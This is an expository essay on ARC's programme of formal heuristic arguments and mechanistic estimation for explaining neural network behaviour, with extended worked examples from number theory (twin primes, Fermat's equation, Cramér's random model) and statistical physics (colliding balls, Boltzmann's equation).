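# Heuristic arguments as revisable explanations of what neural networks do

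## What an explanation weaker than proof would be

A heuristic argument is a chain of deduction with default assumptions filling the gaps. It produces an estimate that further arguments can revise. Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way, informally, about questions they cannot settle by proof. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, has tried to make such arguments precise enough for a computer to evaluate. ARC wants to use them to explain neural networks, programs that often work well for reasons nobody can state. An explanation, in ARC's sense, is a formal argument that describes a network's structure in a form that an estimating program can use, even if no human can read it.

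The proposal dates from November 2022. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) noted that mathematics has a formal theory of proof but not of the looser reasoning that makes people confident of unproved conjectures. They posed building such a theory as an open problem. They took their central rule from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao and did not claim it was new. The connection with AI was easy to miss. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, warned that the sixty-page report had almost no explicit discussion of alignment, which comes up briefly in the last appendix. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a talk on formalizing explanations at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. For a time, the Alignment Research Center described its current work on its website as "formalizing explanations of neural network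 behaviors" and referred readers to a talk and a preprint.

### The quantity to explain

A neural network is a function made of simple layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every entry of the result, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large network has billions, until the outputs score well on examples. After training, the weights θ stay fixed, and the network is a function M_θ that gives each input x one definite output M_θ(x), which anyone who has the weights can compute. We still lack an explanation of why these particular weights produce the network's behavior.

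To ask how a network behaves in general, one also needs an input distribution D, a rule that fixes how likely each input is. In theoretical work D is usually something simple, such as a string of fair coin flips or a list of independent draws from a bell curve. The messages that people type into a chatbot follow some distribution too, but nobody can write it down, and researchers know it only through examples. Given a network and a distribution, the quantity to explain is the average output:

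$$Y = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[M_\theta(x)]$$

An average can measure various properties of a network. If a checking program converts each output to 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the average of the combined function is the network's accuracy. If the checker instead gives 1 to harmful outputs and 0 to the rest, the average is the probability of harm, which ARC most wants to know.

The standard way to estimate Y is sampling, which means running the network on N inputs drawn at random from D and averaging the outputs. This assumes that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. The expected squared error equals the variance of the output divided by N, so the typical error shrinks like 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many runs. For a network that outputs only 0 or 1, 10,000 runs bring the typical error down to half a percentage point or less. Sampling is a hard benchmark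 to beat because it requires no knowledge of the network and works on any network that can be run.

For rare events, however, sampling works badly. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that N samples are essentially useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N, because they will almost certainly contain no instance of the event. The center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives an example of how much knowledge of a network's internals can help. Suppose a checker flags an output only when three conditions hold together, each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of a flag is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by running the whole system and counting flags would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes roughly three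 million.

### Multiplying by default

In that example someone knew that the conditions were independent, but usually nobody knows whether they are. The presumption of independence means multiplying the probabilities of two events unless an argument shows how the events are related.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats the digits of pi as uniformly random when it estimates how often 0 occurs. On that assumption, a digit too far out for anyone to have computed has a 1/10 chance of being 0, and so does the next digit. The presumption of independence then gives a 1/100 chance that both are 0. No one has proved that pi behaves like this. The estimate stands because no one has found a relation between neighboring digits, and it makes no allowance for the chance that someone will. The same steps can give a badly wrong answer.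 Half the digits in the decimal expansion of 1/11, 0.090909…, are 0, so the presumption gives a 1/4 chance of two zeros in a row. The estimate drops to 0 once someone notices that the digits 09 repeat.

An estimate of this kind is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given what is known so far but could be overturned. The repeating block is an example of what ARC calls structure, which is anything that makes a system behave differently from what default assumptions predict. For numerical quantities, the rule is to assume that 𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X]𝔼[Y], and it applies to the values inside a network as well as to digits. The rule itself gives no reason to think that the structure of a trained network is best described as a set of departures from independence, so that remains a separate question.

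### A verifier and an estimator

A formal theory of proof needs a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and outputs one of three verdicts: proved, disproved, or nothing. It stays at nothing until it receives a valid proof, however much suggestive reasoning anyone supplies. Christiano and colleagues proposed a counterpart that they named a heuristic estimator. This hypothetical program, G, takes a quantity Y and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ (the letter has nothing to do with circles here) and always outputs a number, its best guess:

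$$G(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$$

The estimator outputs a default guess when it is given no arguments. To handle a statement, let Y equal 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so that the output serves as a probability. The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single one is final. If Alice has a reason to believe a conjecture and Bob has a reason to doubt it, the estimator must combine their reasons, whereas one valid proof would settle the question.

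An estimator that always produces a number is easy to build but not very useful by itself. Christiano and colleagues describe a deliberately bad one that takes proofs of upper and lower bounds and outputs the midpoint of the best two. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so tangled that nobody can prove anything more about either. A sensible guess for the product AB is 1/4, since it equals 1 only when both A and B do. The best provable bounds are 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule gives 1/2. Exactly one of the four combinations of values must occur, but the rule gives each a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues list six properties meant to rule out results like this, but they knew of no estimator that had all six.

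### Why the existing methods seemed insufficient

Developers today judge networks mainly by testing them on many examples. Because these are only a sample of possible inputs, testing misses rare failures. It also reveals little about how a network might fail on unfamiliar inputs, and it cannot distinguish a network that reaches the right answer in the expected way from one that reaches it another way. Researchers who want to know more have had two options.

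Interpretability researchers look inside a network for parts whose roles a person can understand. Christiano and colleagues doubted that all networks work in a way people can follow, and that anyone had precisely defined "understanding" a network. Formal verification has an exact standard, a machine-checked proof, but they worried that this standard is too high because there may be no reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small networks.

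In a network that recognizes images, interpretability researchers traced the weights that connect an "early curve detector", a neuron that responds to curves, to a "late curve detector" in a later layer. To prove that the late neuron responds to curves because the early one does, one would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the signal, along with every other interfering neuron. Each interaction that cannot be ruled out adds an error term, which the proof must bound at its worst possible value, and this loosens the guarantee. In practice, researchers assume that there is no anti-detector until someone points one out. The Alignment Research Center proposes to formalize this habit by assuming no structure by default, searching thoroughly for some, and revising the explanation whenever any is found.

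Jenner placed heuristic arguments between the two older approaches, proof and human understanding. A machine could check them, as it checks proofs, but they would not need certainty and might be much easier to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stronger case against proof than against human understanding. Proving that something has no structure is notoriously hard, and mathematicians cannot do it even for the digits of pi. The case against human understanding is only a suspicion, and ARC's plan does not avoid the difficulties of interpretability research. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, finding any explanation is probably much easier than finding one that a person can follow, but an obstacle that blocked ARC's search would likely block interpretability too.

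### What the argument should deliver

Taken together, ARC's papers and posts ask six things of a formal heuristic argument about a network:

1. an estimate of the quantity in question, however little anyone yet knows;
2. a revised estimate when a further relevant argument arrives;
3. a reason why the quantity has the value it has, and not only evidence that it does;
4. a form that a program can check;
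5. a length comparable to that of the network itself;
6. a feasible method of finding it.

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off than the default. Christiano and colleagues think that no estimator can avoid this, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

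The requirement to give a reason rules out sampling, which would otherwise count as a heuristic estimator. If a network outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that its average output is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues grant that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because there is no key consideration to overlook. But it doesn't explain why the network outputs 1. If someone scrambled the program cryptographically, so that its code revealed nothing, the thousand outputs would be the same. Using a fixed list of random-looking inputs instead of random ones would reveal just as little about the cause.

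ARC therefore wants a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from how the system is built. (The 2022 paper used the word "deductive".) In an example from the 2025 post on sampling, the only available argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, but the estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, about 0.0001 when n is 20, because the runs determine the outputs for only those hundred inputs. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator may output 1 only after receiving it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from June 2026, states the rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, for the network, any part of it, or anything computed from it. The same account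 acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". That is a real weakness in a program that aims to formalize something, although ARC considers its shared judgment of cases good enough to guide research.

Checking by machine is especially important because the explanations that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants would be very large. A table of a network's outputs on every input would completely describe its behavior, but for 100-bit inputs it would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. An explanation short enough for a person to read would probably leave out most of what a large network does. ARC aims for an explanation about as big as the network. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), ARC hoped for an argument with at most 175 billion parameters of its own. Nobody could read an argument that long, so any trust in the result has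 to rest on the estimator.

The same post described finding such an argument as the main technical risk. A formal definition would at least turn the task into a search with a computable score, and training a network is already an enormous search of that kind. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, with a similar amount of compute. In an August talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) argued from the history of mathematics that explanations of surprising computations might always exist and might also be efficient to discover. Experience with trained networks is less encouraging so far. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) reported that, among a set of small trained networks, the largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that substantial work on one with 432 had not led to full understanding.

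*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) sets out a mechanistic method from ARC that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. As of late 2026, ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. Christiano is back at ARC as executive director. He has also joined OpenAI's board, as Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

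## Twin primes and Fermat's equation

Number theorists reasoned from default assumptions long before anyone applied such reasoning to neural networks. Number theory is a good first case because computers can test estimates by counting primes or searching for solutions up to very large numbers, and a proof occasionally shows whether an estimate was right.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. According to the twin prime conjecture there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. Christiano and colleagues use it as their leading example of a heuristic argument. They ask how many pairs x, x + 2 lie below some number N. By the prime number theorem, a number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for x + 2. Nobody knows how to calculate the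 probability that both are prime, so the argument presumes independence and multiplies:

$$\mathbb{P}(x \text{ and } x+2 \text{ are both prime}) \approx \frac{1}{\ln N} \times \frac{1}{\ln N} = \frac{1}{\ln^2 N}$$

That makes about N/ln²N pairs below N. To conclude that there are infinitely many pairs, we have to presume independence a second time. Under the rule in Tao (2012), *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, we treat the events as independent and add up their probabilities. If the sum is infinite, we expect infinitely many of the events to happen, and if it is finite, only finitely many. For twin primes the sum is infinite, so the conjecture has probability 1 under this heuristic.

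But x and x + 2 are obviously related, since if one is odd, so is the other. Casselman, in *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, corrects for such relations one prime at a time. Take a prime q. If two numbers were unrelated, the chance that q divides neither would be (1 − 1/q)². For x and x + 2 the chance is different. When q is 2, both numbers are odd half the time, whereas independence gives a quarter, so the estimate doubles. When q is odd, x has to avoid two of the q possible remainders, the one that makes x a multiple of q and the one that makes x + 2 a multiple. The chance of that is 1 − 2/q, so the estimate changes by the factor

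$$\frac{1 - 2/q}{(1 - 1/q)^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{(q-1)^2}$$

This is 3/4 for q = 3, 15/16 for q = 5 and 35/36 for q = 7. Starting from 2, the running product falls to 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and converges to 1.3203. Half of that, 0.6602, is the twin prime constant C₂. The corrected estimate is therefore 2C₂N/ln²N, about 30% above the original one. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the formula in 1923, having derived it by a harder method. Casselman credits the simpler derivation to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser.

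The formula needs one more correction before it can be compared with a real count, because N/ln²N treats primes as equally scarce at all sizes below N, when they are denser among smaller numbers. Adding up 1/ln²x for every x below N fixes this. The sum makes the arithmetic more careful without adding any new idea about how x and x + 2 are related. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) gives the actual count below one million and the fully corrected estimate; the other figures follow from the formulas.

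| Twin prime pairs below one million | Number |
|---|---|
| Presuming independence, N/ln²N | 5,239 |
| Presuming independence, adding up 1/ln²x | 6,247 |
| With the twin prime constant, 2C₂N/ln²N | 6,917 |
| With the twin prime constant, adding up 2C₂/ln²x | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The simplest estimate of the number of twin prime pairs below one million is 36% too low, and the best is 1% too high. Below ten billion there are 27,412,679 pairs, and the best estimate is off by about 1,260. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) applies the same method to other kinds of primes and to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and checks the estimates against computer searches.

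Casselman's derivation corrects a ratio at each prime and leaves 1/ln N unchanged. Christiano and colleagues sketch a more ambitious argument that also derives 1/ln N from divisibility, by multiplying the factors 1 − 1/q for every prime q below x. They treat the product as an equation for the density of primes and find that 1/ln x solves it. But as Ekedahl points out in *Prime number heuristics*, the product over the actual primes is about 0.56/ln x. Using only the primes up to √x gives 1.12/ln x, even though every composite number below x has a prime factor in that range. The presumption of independence fails for large primes. For instance, two primes above √x can't both divide the same number below x, because their product is larger than x. Ekedahl then assumes that a pair of related numbers needs the same correction as a pair of unrelated ones, so the error cancels in the ratio of their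 estimates. The table suggests that this is right, but it is another default assumption.

### Chance and overlooked relations

The first version of the argument applies equally well to pairs x, x + 1. It predicts about N/ln²N pairs of consecutive numbers below N that are both prime and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Correcting prime by prime fixes the mistake, since the factor for q = 2 is 0. Casselman gives a slightly less obvious example, the pattern p, p + 2, p + 4. One of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so they are all prime only for 3, 5, 7.

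Christiano and colleagues use the failure to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance. Near 10,000, a given pair x, x + 2 has roughly a 1/100 chance of being twin primes, so we should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, though finding none or several would not be very surprising. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Including the twin prime constant raises the expected number to about 1.6, and a random sequence would produce four or more about 7% of the time. The result is therefore a little lucky but doesn't need a special explanation.

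The other is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will point out a relation that the estimate ignored. It does not shrink as N grows, and no number in the calculation measures it. The argument gave a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, and it was wrong. A probability of 1 in a heuristic argument rules out doubt due to chance only if nobody has overlooked anything important.

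Tao states the procedure as two rules. The basic heuristic is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. If there is an obvious correlation and no one suspects any others, the advanced heuristic is to treat the events as independent once the cause of the correlation is held fixed. For twin primes, the cause is the remainders that x leaves when divided by small primes. Tao calls the procedure extremely vague, because people have to decide for themselves what counts as an obvious reason. Christiano and colleagues want a program that can apply both rules without that judgment.

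### Fermat's equation for fourth powers

Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so anyone can compare the heuristic argument with the answer. Christiano and colleagues present the argument in detail because it goes through several revisions.

Fix a, and let b be any number up to a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, in a range of aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of those numbers have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. About (2^{1/n} − 1)a of them are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is roughly

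$$\frac{a \times (2^{1/n} - 1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{2^{1/n} - 1}{a^{\,n-2}}$$

The last step is to add up the chances for every a, again assuming independence. For n = 2 the sum is infinite, and there are in fact infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 3 the sum also diverges, but very slowly. For n ≥ 4 it is finite and small. The probability of at least one solution comes to 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all higher n together.

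The 2.8% estimate for fourth powers can be revised by checking individual cases. It adds up many small chances, and the largest is a 0.5% chance of a solution with a = 6, which is easy to check by hand. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and twice 6⁴ is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴ and so is not a fourth power. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Checking a modest number of further cases would lower it below 0.01%, but Christiano and colleagues check only this one and look for relations instead.

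Solutions for different values of a are not independent, because multiplying a, b and c in one solution by any whole number greater than 1 gives another. If there is no solution with a smaller a, then a and b cannot share a factor, since dividing it out would give such a solution. This rules out about 39% of the candidates on average and reduces the estimate to 1.4%.

Two further considerations raise the estimate again. Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are most common near the bottom of the range, and fourth powers are also somewhat more common there, so the two coincide more often than an even spread would suggest. This increases the estimate by 18%, to 1.7%. Every fourth power also leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Together with the ban on shared factors, this makes a match a third more likely, which brings the estimate to 2.2%. Other divisors require similar adjustments, some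 up and some down.

The true probability is 0, as Fermat proved for exponent 4. Two of the four revisions therefore moved the estimate in the wrong direction, although all four were valid. None of them changed the conclusion that we should expect no solution, or the heuristic reason for it, which is that fourth powers are scarce.

### Cubes, and a conjecture of Euler's

For cubes, the argument assigns a probability of 1 to a solution existing, but none exists. It predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If three solutions were expected, chance alone would produce this result about 5% of the time, so the search gives reason to doubt the argument but doesn't refute it.

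What overturns the estimate is an identity. Suppose that a³ + b³ = c³, and write u for a³ and v for b³. Then

$$(u^3 + 6u^2v + 3uv^2 - v^3)^3 + (v^3 + 6uv^2 + 3u^2v - u^3)^3 = \big(3abc\,(u^2 + uv + v^2)\big)^3$$

So one solution generates another, much larger one, which generates another in turn, and these are not just multiples of the first. Because solutions come in families, the expected number can be infinite even though the most likely number is zero, just as a lottery ticket can have a high average payout and still almost always lose. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis uses the identity to trace every large solution back to smaller ones. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. The identity is far easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and mathematicians found it centuries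 earlier.

Tao describes the same failure more generally. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ defines an elliptic curve, a kind of curve with a rule for combining known solutions into new ones. For a typical equation of this kind, the heuristic predicts a slowly growing number of solutions. That prediction is reasonable for these equations as a group but misleading for individual ones, because some have most of the solutions and others, including Fermat's, have only finitely many.

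In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers either. The heuristic argument disagrees. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and the chance that the sum is a fourth power is of the order of 1/N³. Each doubling of N should therefore add about the same small number of solutions, which makes infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest counterexample by computer:

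$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4$$

The heuristic argument was right, and it explained why nobody had found a solution for more than two centuries, which had looked like support for Euler. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as the exception, and think that a prediction of very few solutions is usually correct. However, the basic argument predicts the same slow growth in the number of solutions for both equations, so someone who knew only that argument could not have told which prediction to trust.

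### Random models and where they break

Number theorists often replace the primes with a random set instead of building a new argument for each question. Harald Cramér proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1936. It includes each whole number n from 3 upward with probability 1/ln n, independently of the rest. If a statement is almost certainly true of the resulting set, number theorists expect it to be true of the primes. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam replaced the nth powers in Fermat's equation with random sets of similar density, and proved that the corresponding version of Fermat's last theorem would almost surely hold.

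Cramér's model is easy to use, and mathematicians still use it. *Gilbreath's conjecture*, a recent preprint by Zachary Chase, Zach Hunter and Tao, applies a version of it to an old puzzle about repeatedly taking differences between neighboring primes. But the model ignores divisibility. *Are There Infinitely Many Primes?* (2007) notes that when p is an odd prime, the model gives p + 1 a chance of being prime, although p + 1 is then even and so can't be prime. The model also fails to predict the twin prime constant and Chebyshev's bias, a slight tendency of primes to leave remainder 3 instead of 1 when divided by 4.

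For decades number theorists thought that such flaws did not matter for large-scale questions, like how many primes lie in an interval of length ln³x just above x. The model predicts about ln²x primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that, however large x gets, some of these intervals still contain more primes than predicted by at least a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer.

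Maier's method shows that the model misses a pattern created by small primes. The method uses intervals of equal length that start at multiples of P, the product of all the primes up to some limit. Adding a multiple of P to a number does not change which of these small primes divide it, so they rule out the same positions in every interval. The number of positions left depends on the length of the interval, and for suitable lengths it differs from the average by a fixed proportion. Primes can occur only in the remaining positions, so the intervals as a whole contain too many primes or too few.

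*Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014) lists János Pintz (2007) among those who found further faults. The contradiction Pintz found affects essentially every model of this type that treats the numbers as independent. Oddly, Brent finds that a corrected model fits twin primes better than the primes themselves.

A newer model, from *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019), does not treat numbers as independent. It makes one random choice per prime instead of one per number. For each prime p up to a limit, it picks a remainder at random and removes every number that leaves that remainder on division by p. When p is 2, this removes either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, so two consecutive numbers can never both survive, which rules out the mistake about x and x + 1. *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc* (Ford, 2020) gives the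 limit as roughly x^0.56, which leaves the survivors about as dense as the primes.

The models give different answers to some questions that computers cannot settle, such as how large the gap between neighboring primes below x can become. Cramér's model suggests that the largest gaps come close to ln²x. In 1995 Andrew Granville took small divisors into account and argued that the largest gaps reach at least 1.12 times that size. Up to 10¹⁸, the highest computed ratio of a gap to ln²x is about 0.92, according to *Probabilistic models for primes and large gaps* (2019), a set of slides by Banks, Ford and Tao. That figure is compatible with both predictions.

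### Why a list of models is not a theory

Christiano and colleagues have several objections to giving a computer the list of models that number theorists use, although a number theorist who knows these models can answer many questions. Each model covers a narrow range of questions, and they would prefer to derive something like Cramér's model from simpler principles than to add it to a long list of "heuristic axioms". People also decide informally when a model applies. They usually trust Cramér's model for "global" questions about the primes, without defining "global" exactly, and Maier's theorem shows that experts can misjudge when a model applies for half a century. Many good heuristic arguments, including ones about colliding balls or the output of cryptographic functions, use no random model at all.

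The deepest problem is how to correct a heuristic model. The twin prime constant corrects Cramér's model by adding a fact about the primes' divisibility by small primes. A natural general rule would let us treat the primes as a random set with any property we can prove they have. Christiano and colleagues point out that this rule leads to arbitrary conclusions.

An example is easy to construct. Let T be the complete list of primes below 1,000, which a random set would match with a minuscule probability. The statement "either T is correct, or there are no twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100" is true and easy to prove, because T is correct. But almost all random sets that satisfy the statement do so by having no twin primes in that range, because so few match T. The rule therefore makes it nearly certain that the range contains no twin primes, although it contains four pairs. A person sees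 immediately that the statement is a trick. An estimator would need a principle that accepts the fact about small divisors and gives no weight to the trick, and nobody has written one down. Logical induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, would learn to rely on good heuristic arguments only from their past successes.

### The track record

Schneider (2026) quotes Tao's remark that random models let analytic number theorists confidently predict the answers to a large proportion of their open problems. To quantify this, Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. Cramér's model alone would cover about 30%, and counting arguments like the one for Fermat's equation about 6%. They thought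 an expert could do so for 90%. Most of the exceptions were statements too technical for them to judge.

They warn against taking these figures too seriously. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could have been too generous in their own judgments, and they could not measure how often equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions. The problems are also open, so the count does not show how often the arguments are right. Many conjectures become famous because a heuristic argument supports them, so the list is a favorable sample. Number theory may also be unusually well suited to this kind of reasoning.

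Cases that have since been settled are better evidence. One is the equation aᵘ + bᵛ = cʷ, where the exponents may differ. The heuristic predicts finitely many solutions when all three exponents are at least 4. This is wrong, because 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ for every k. Requiring that a, b and c have no common factor excludes these counterexamples, and Henri Darmon and Granville proved the corrected prediction for any fixed choice of such exponents.

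The most important confirmation came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from its predicted value by at most about √x, apart from logarithmic factors. A random set like Cramér's would have an error of roughly that size, so the model had long been a reason to believe the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files of the computer-checked version, and then a second, independently written checker, without errors.

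The proof also shows how much sharper heuristic estimates can be than proven bounds. In 1920, Cramér deduced from the Riemann hypothesis that gaps between primes near x are at most a constant times √x ln x, and this is now a theorem. For x = 10¹⁸, √x ln x is about 40 billion, while the ln²x from Cramér's model is about 1,700.

The twin prime conjecture, Goldbach's conjecture and the Hardy–Littlewood formula for the number of twin primes are all still open, and none is known to follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Progress on twin primes has come from a weaker problem, finding the smallest distance such that infinitely many pairs of primes are provably at most that far apart. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that 70 million is enough, and others reduced this to 246 within about a year. The bound stayed at 246 until August and September 2026, when several groups lowered it in quick succession. The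 OpenAI researcher Weijie Su reached 186 with an internal version of the model GPT-6 Astra. Su told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the record would not last long, but that better calculation alone will not bring the number down to 2. Even with a strong unproved assumption about how primes are distributed, the known methods cannot get below 6 because of the parity barrier, a structural limit on what sieve methods, the main tool in this work, can prove.

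## Colliding balls, magnets and spin glasses

A gas or a magnet has too many parts to follow one by one, so physicists have presumed independence since the nineteenth century. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the practice with a system small enough to simulate.

### Fifteen balls on a pool table

The table is frictionless, 2 meters long and 1 meter wide, and a line divides it into two squares. Fifteen perfectly elastic balls, each 1 centimeter in radius, start at random positions in the left half. Each moves at 1 meter per second in a random direction. What is the probability that most of them are in the left half 20 seconds later?

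An exact answer would require a probability distribution over 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. This distribution is simple at the start but soon becomes too messy to describe. Christiano and colleagues therefore presume that the balls are independent of each other, while still tracking how each ball's velocity relates to its position. All the balls start with the same distribution, so a single distribution over four numbers describes any of them.

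A computer can update this distribution in short time steps. Between collisions, a ball travels in a straight line and bounces off the walls. To find its chance of hitting another ball, the computer considers every position and velocity that a second ball could have while touching it, weights them by the same four-number distribution, and multiplies by 14 because there are 14 other balls. The laws of elastic collision then give the new velocity. The imbalance between the two halves shrinks exponentially, and after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half. If we assume independence again, the probability that most of the balls are on the left is almost exactly 1/2. The calculation would take no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which are too many to simulate even once.

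The estimate overlooks one kind of start. If all fifteen balls move almost parallel to the dividing line and are far enough apart sideways, they never collide and never leave the left half. A ball stays roughly in its column for t seconds with probability of order 1/t, so all fifteen do so with probability of order 1/t¹⁵. At 20 seconds that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, ignoring constants. But anything that shrinks exponentially eventually falls below 1/t¹⁵, so at long times these rare starts account for most of the remaining bias toward the left. The presumption of independence misses them because it treats every pair of balls as having a fresh chance to collide at each step, even when they are moving in separate columns. The omission hardly matters at 20 seconds, but it makes the estimate wrong about how fast the bias disappears.

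Proving that the estimate overlooks nothing more important would be much harder. Christiano and colleagues point out that this kind of estimate would be completely wrong about a physical system that gives rise to complex life, so proving it accurate would in effect require proving that life rarely evolves in the system. They do not see how to rule out life even on a very large pool table, where the initial imbalance is a source of free energy, although they say a proof might be possible there because the imbalance vanishes so quickly.

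### Molecular chaos

Ludwig Boltzmann made the same assumption about gases in 1872. Let f(t, x, v) be the density of particles at time t with position x and velocity v. Boltzmann took the rate of collisions between particles with velocities v and v⁎ to be proportional to the product of their densities, which amounts to presuming that two particles about to collide are independent. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos. It leads to the Boltzmann equation:

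$$\partial_t f + v\cdot\nabla_x f = \int \big(f(v')f(v'_*) - f(v)f(v_*)\big)\,\big((v-v_*)\cdot\omega\big)_+\,dv_*\,d\omega$$

The left side describes particles drifting in straight lines. On the right, the first product counts collisions that produce a particle with velocity v, and the second counts those that remove one. The remaining factor accounts for the speed and angle ω of the impact. The pool-table calculation uses essentially the same equation, with walls added.

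Boltzmann deduced that the entropy of the gas, −∫ f log f, can never decrease. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well backward. If someone reverses every velocity on the pool table after 20 seconds, all fifteen balls will be back in the left half 20 seconds later. But the distribution for a single ball is nearly even at the moment of reversal, so the heuristic estimate is still 1/2. In 1896 Ernst Zermelo raised another objection, based on Henri Poincaré's proof that an isolated system in a closed container almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. Its entropy must therefore eventually come down again. Boltzmann replied that for a gas the wait would be absurdly long.

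Both objections show that Boltzmann's conclusion cannot hold for every starting state at all times, but it may still hold for typical starting states over reasonable periods. In the reversed pool game, the presumption of independence is false because balls about to collide have a shared history of collisions that relates their velocities. Most collisions in the original game are between balls with no such history.

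Oscar Lanford turned this idea into a theorem in 1975. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting, in which the number of spheres grows while their diameter shrinks, at rates that keep the average time between a particle's collisions fixed. The spheres start out independent, except that they cannot overlap. Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation describes the gas in this limit, so an irreversible equation can follow from reversible laws. The key step is to show that particles with a shared history almost never meet again.

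The theorem holds only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. In a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, that average is on the order of a billionth of a second. Lanford's method adds up all possible collision histories, and the sum stops converging after that small fraction. On the pool table, a rough calculation has each ball hitting another about every three seconds, so a similar theorem would hold for only a small fraction of three seconds, far short of the full 20.

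Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed the restriction in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). They divide time into short steps. At each step they separate out the part of the distribution in which particles are independent, compare it with Boltzmann's equation, and carry forward only the correlations. Any particular repeated encounter is improbable because it requires precisely aligned paths, but over long periods such encounters can occur in a vast number of ways. Using an algorithm that cuts the web of collisions into pieces of one or two collisions, they show that the improbability outweighs the number of ways. The result holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution. The citation for Deng's Fields Medal, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026), names this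 derivation.

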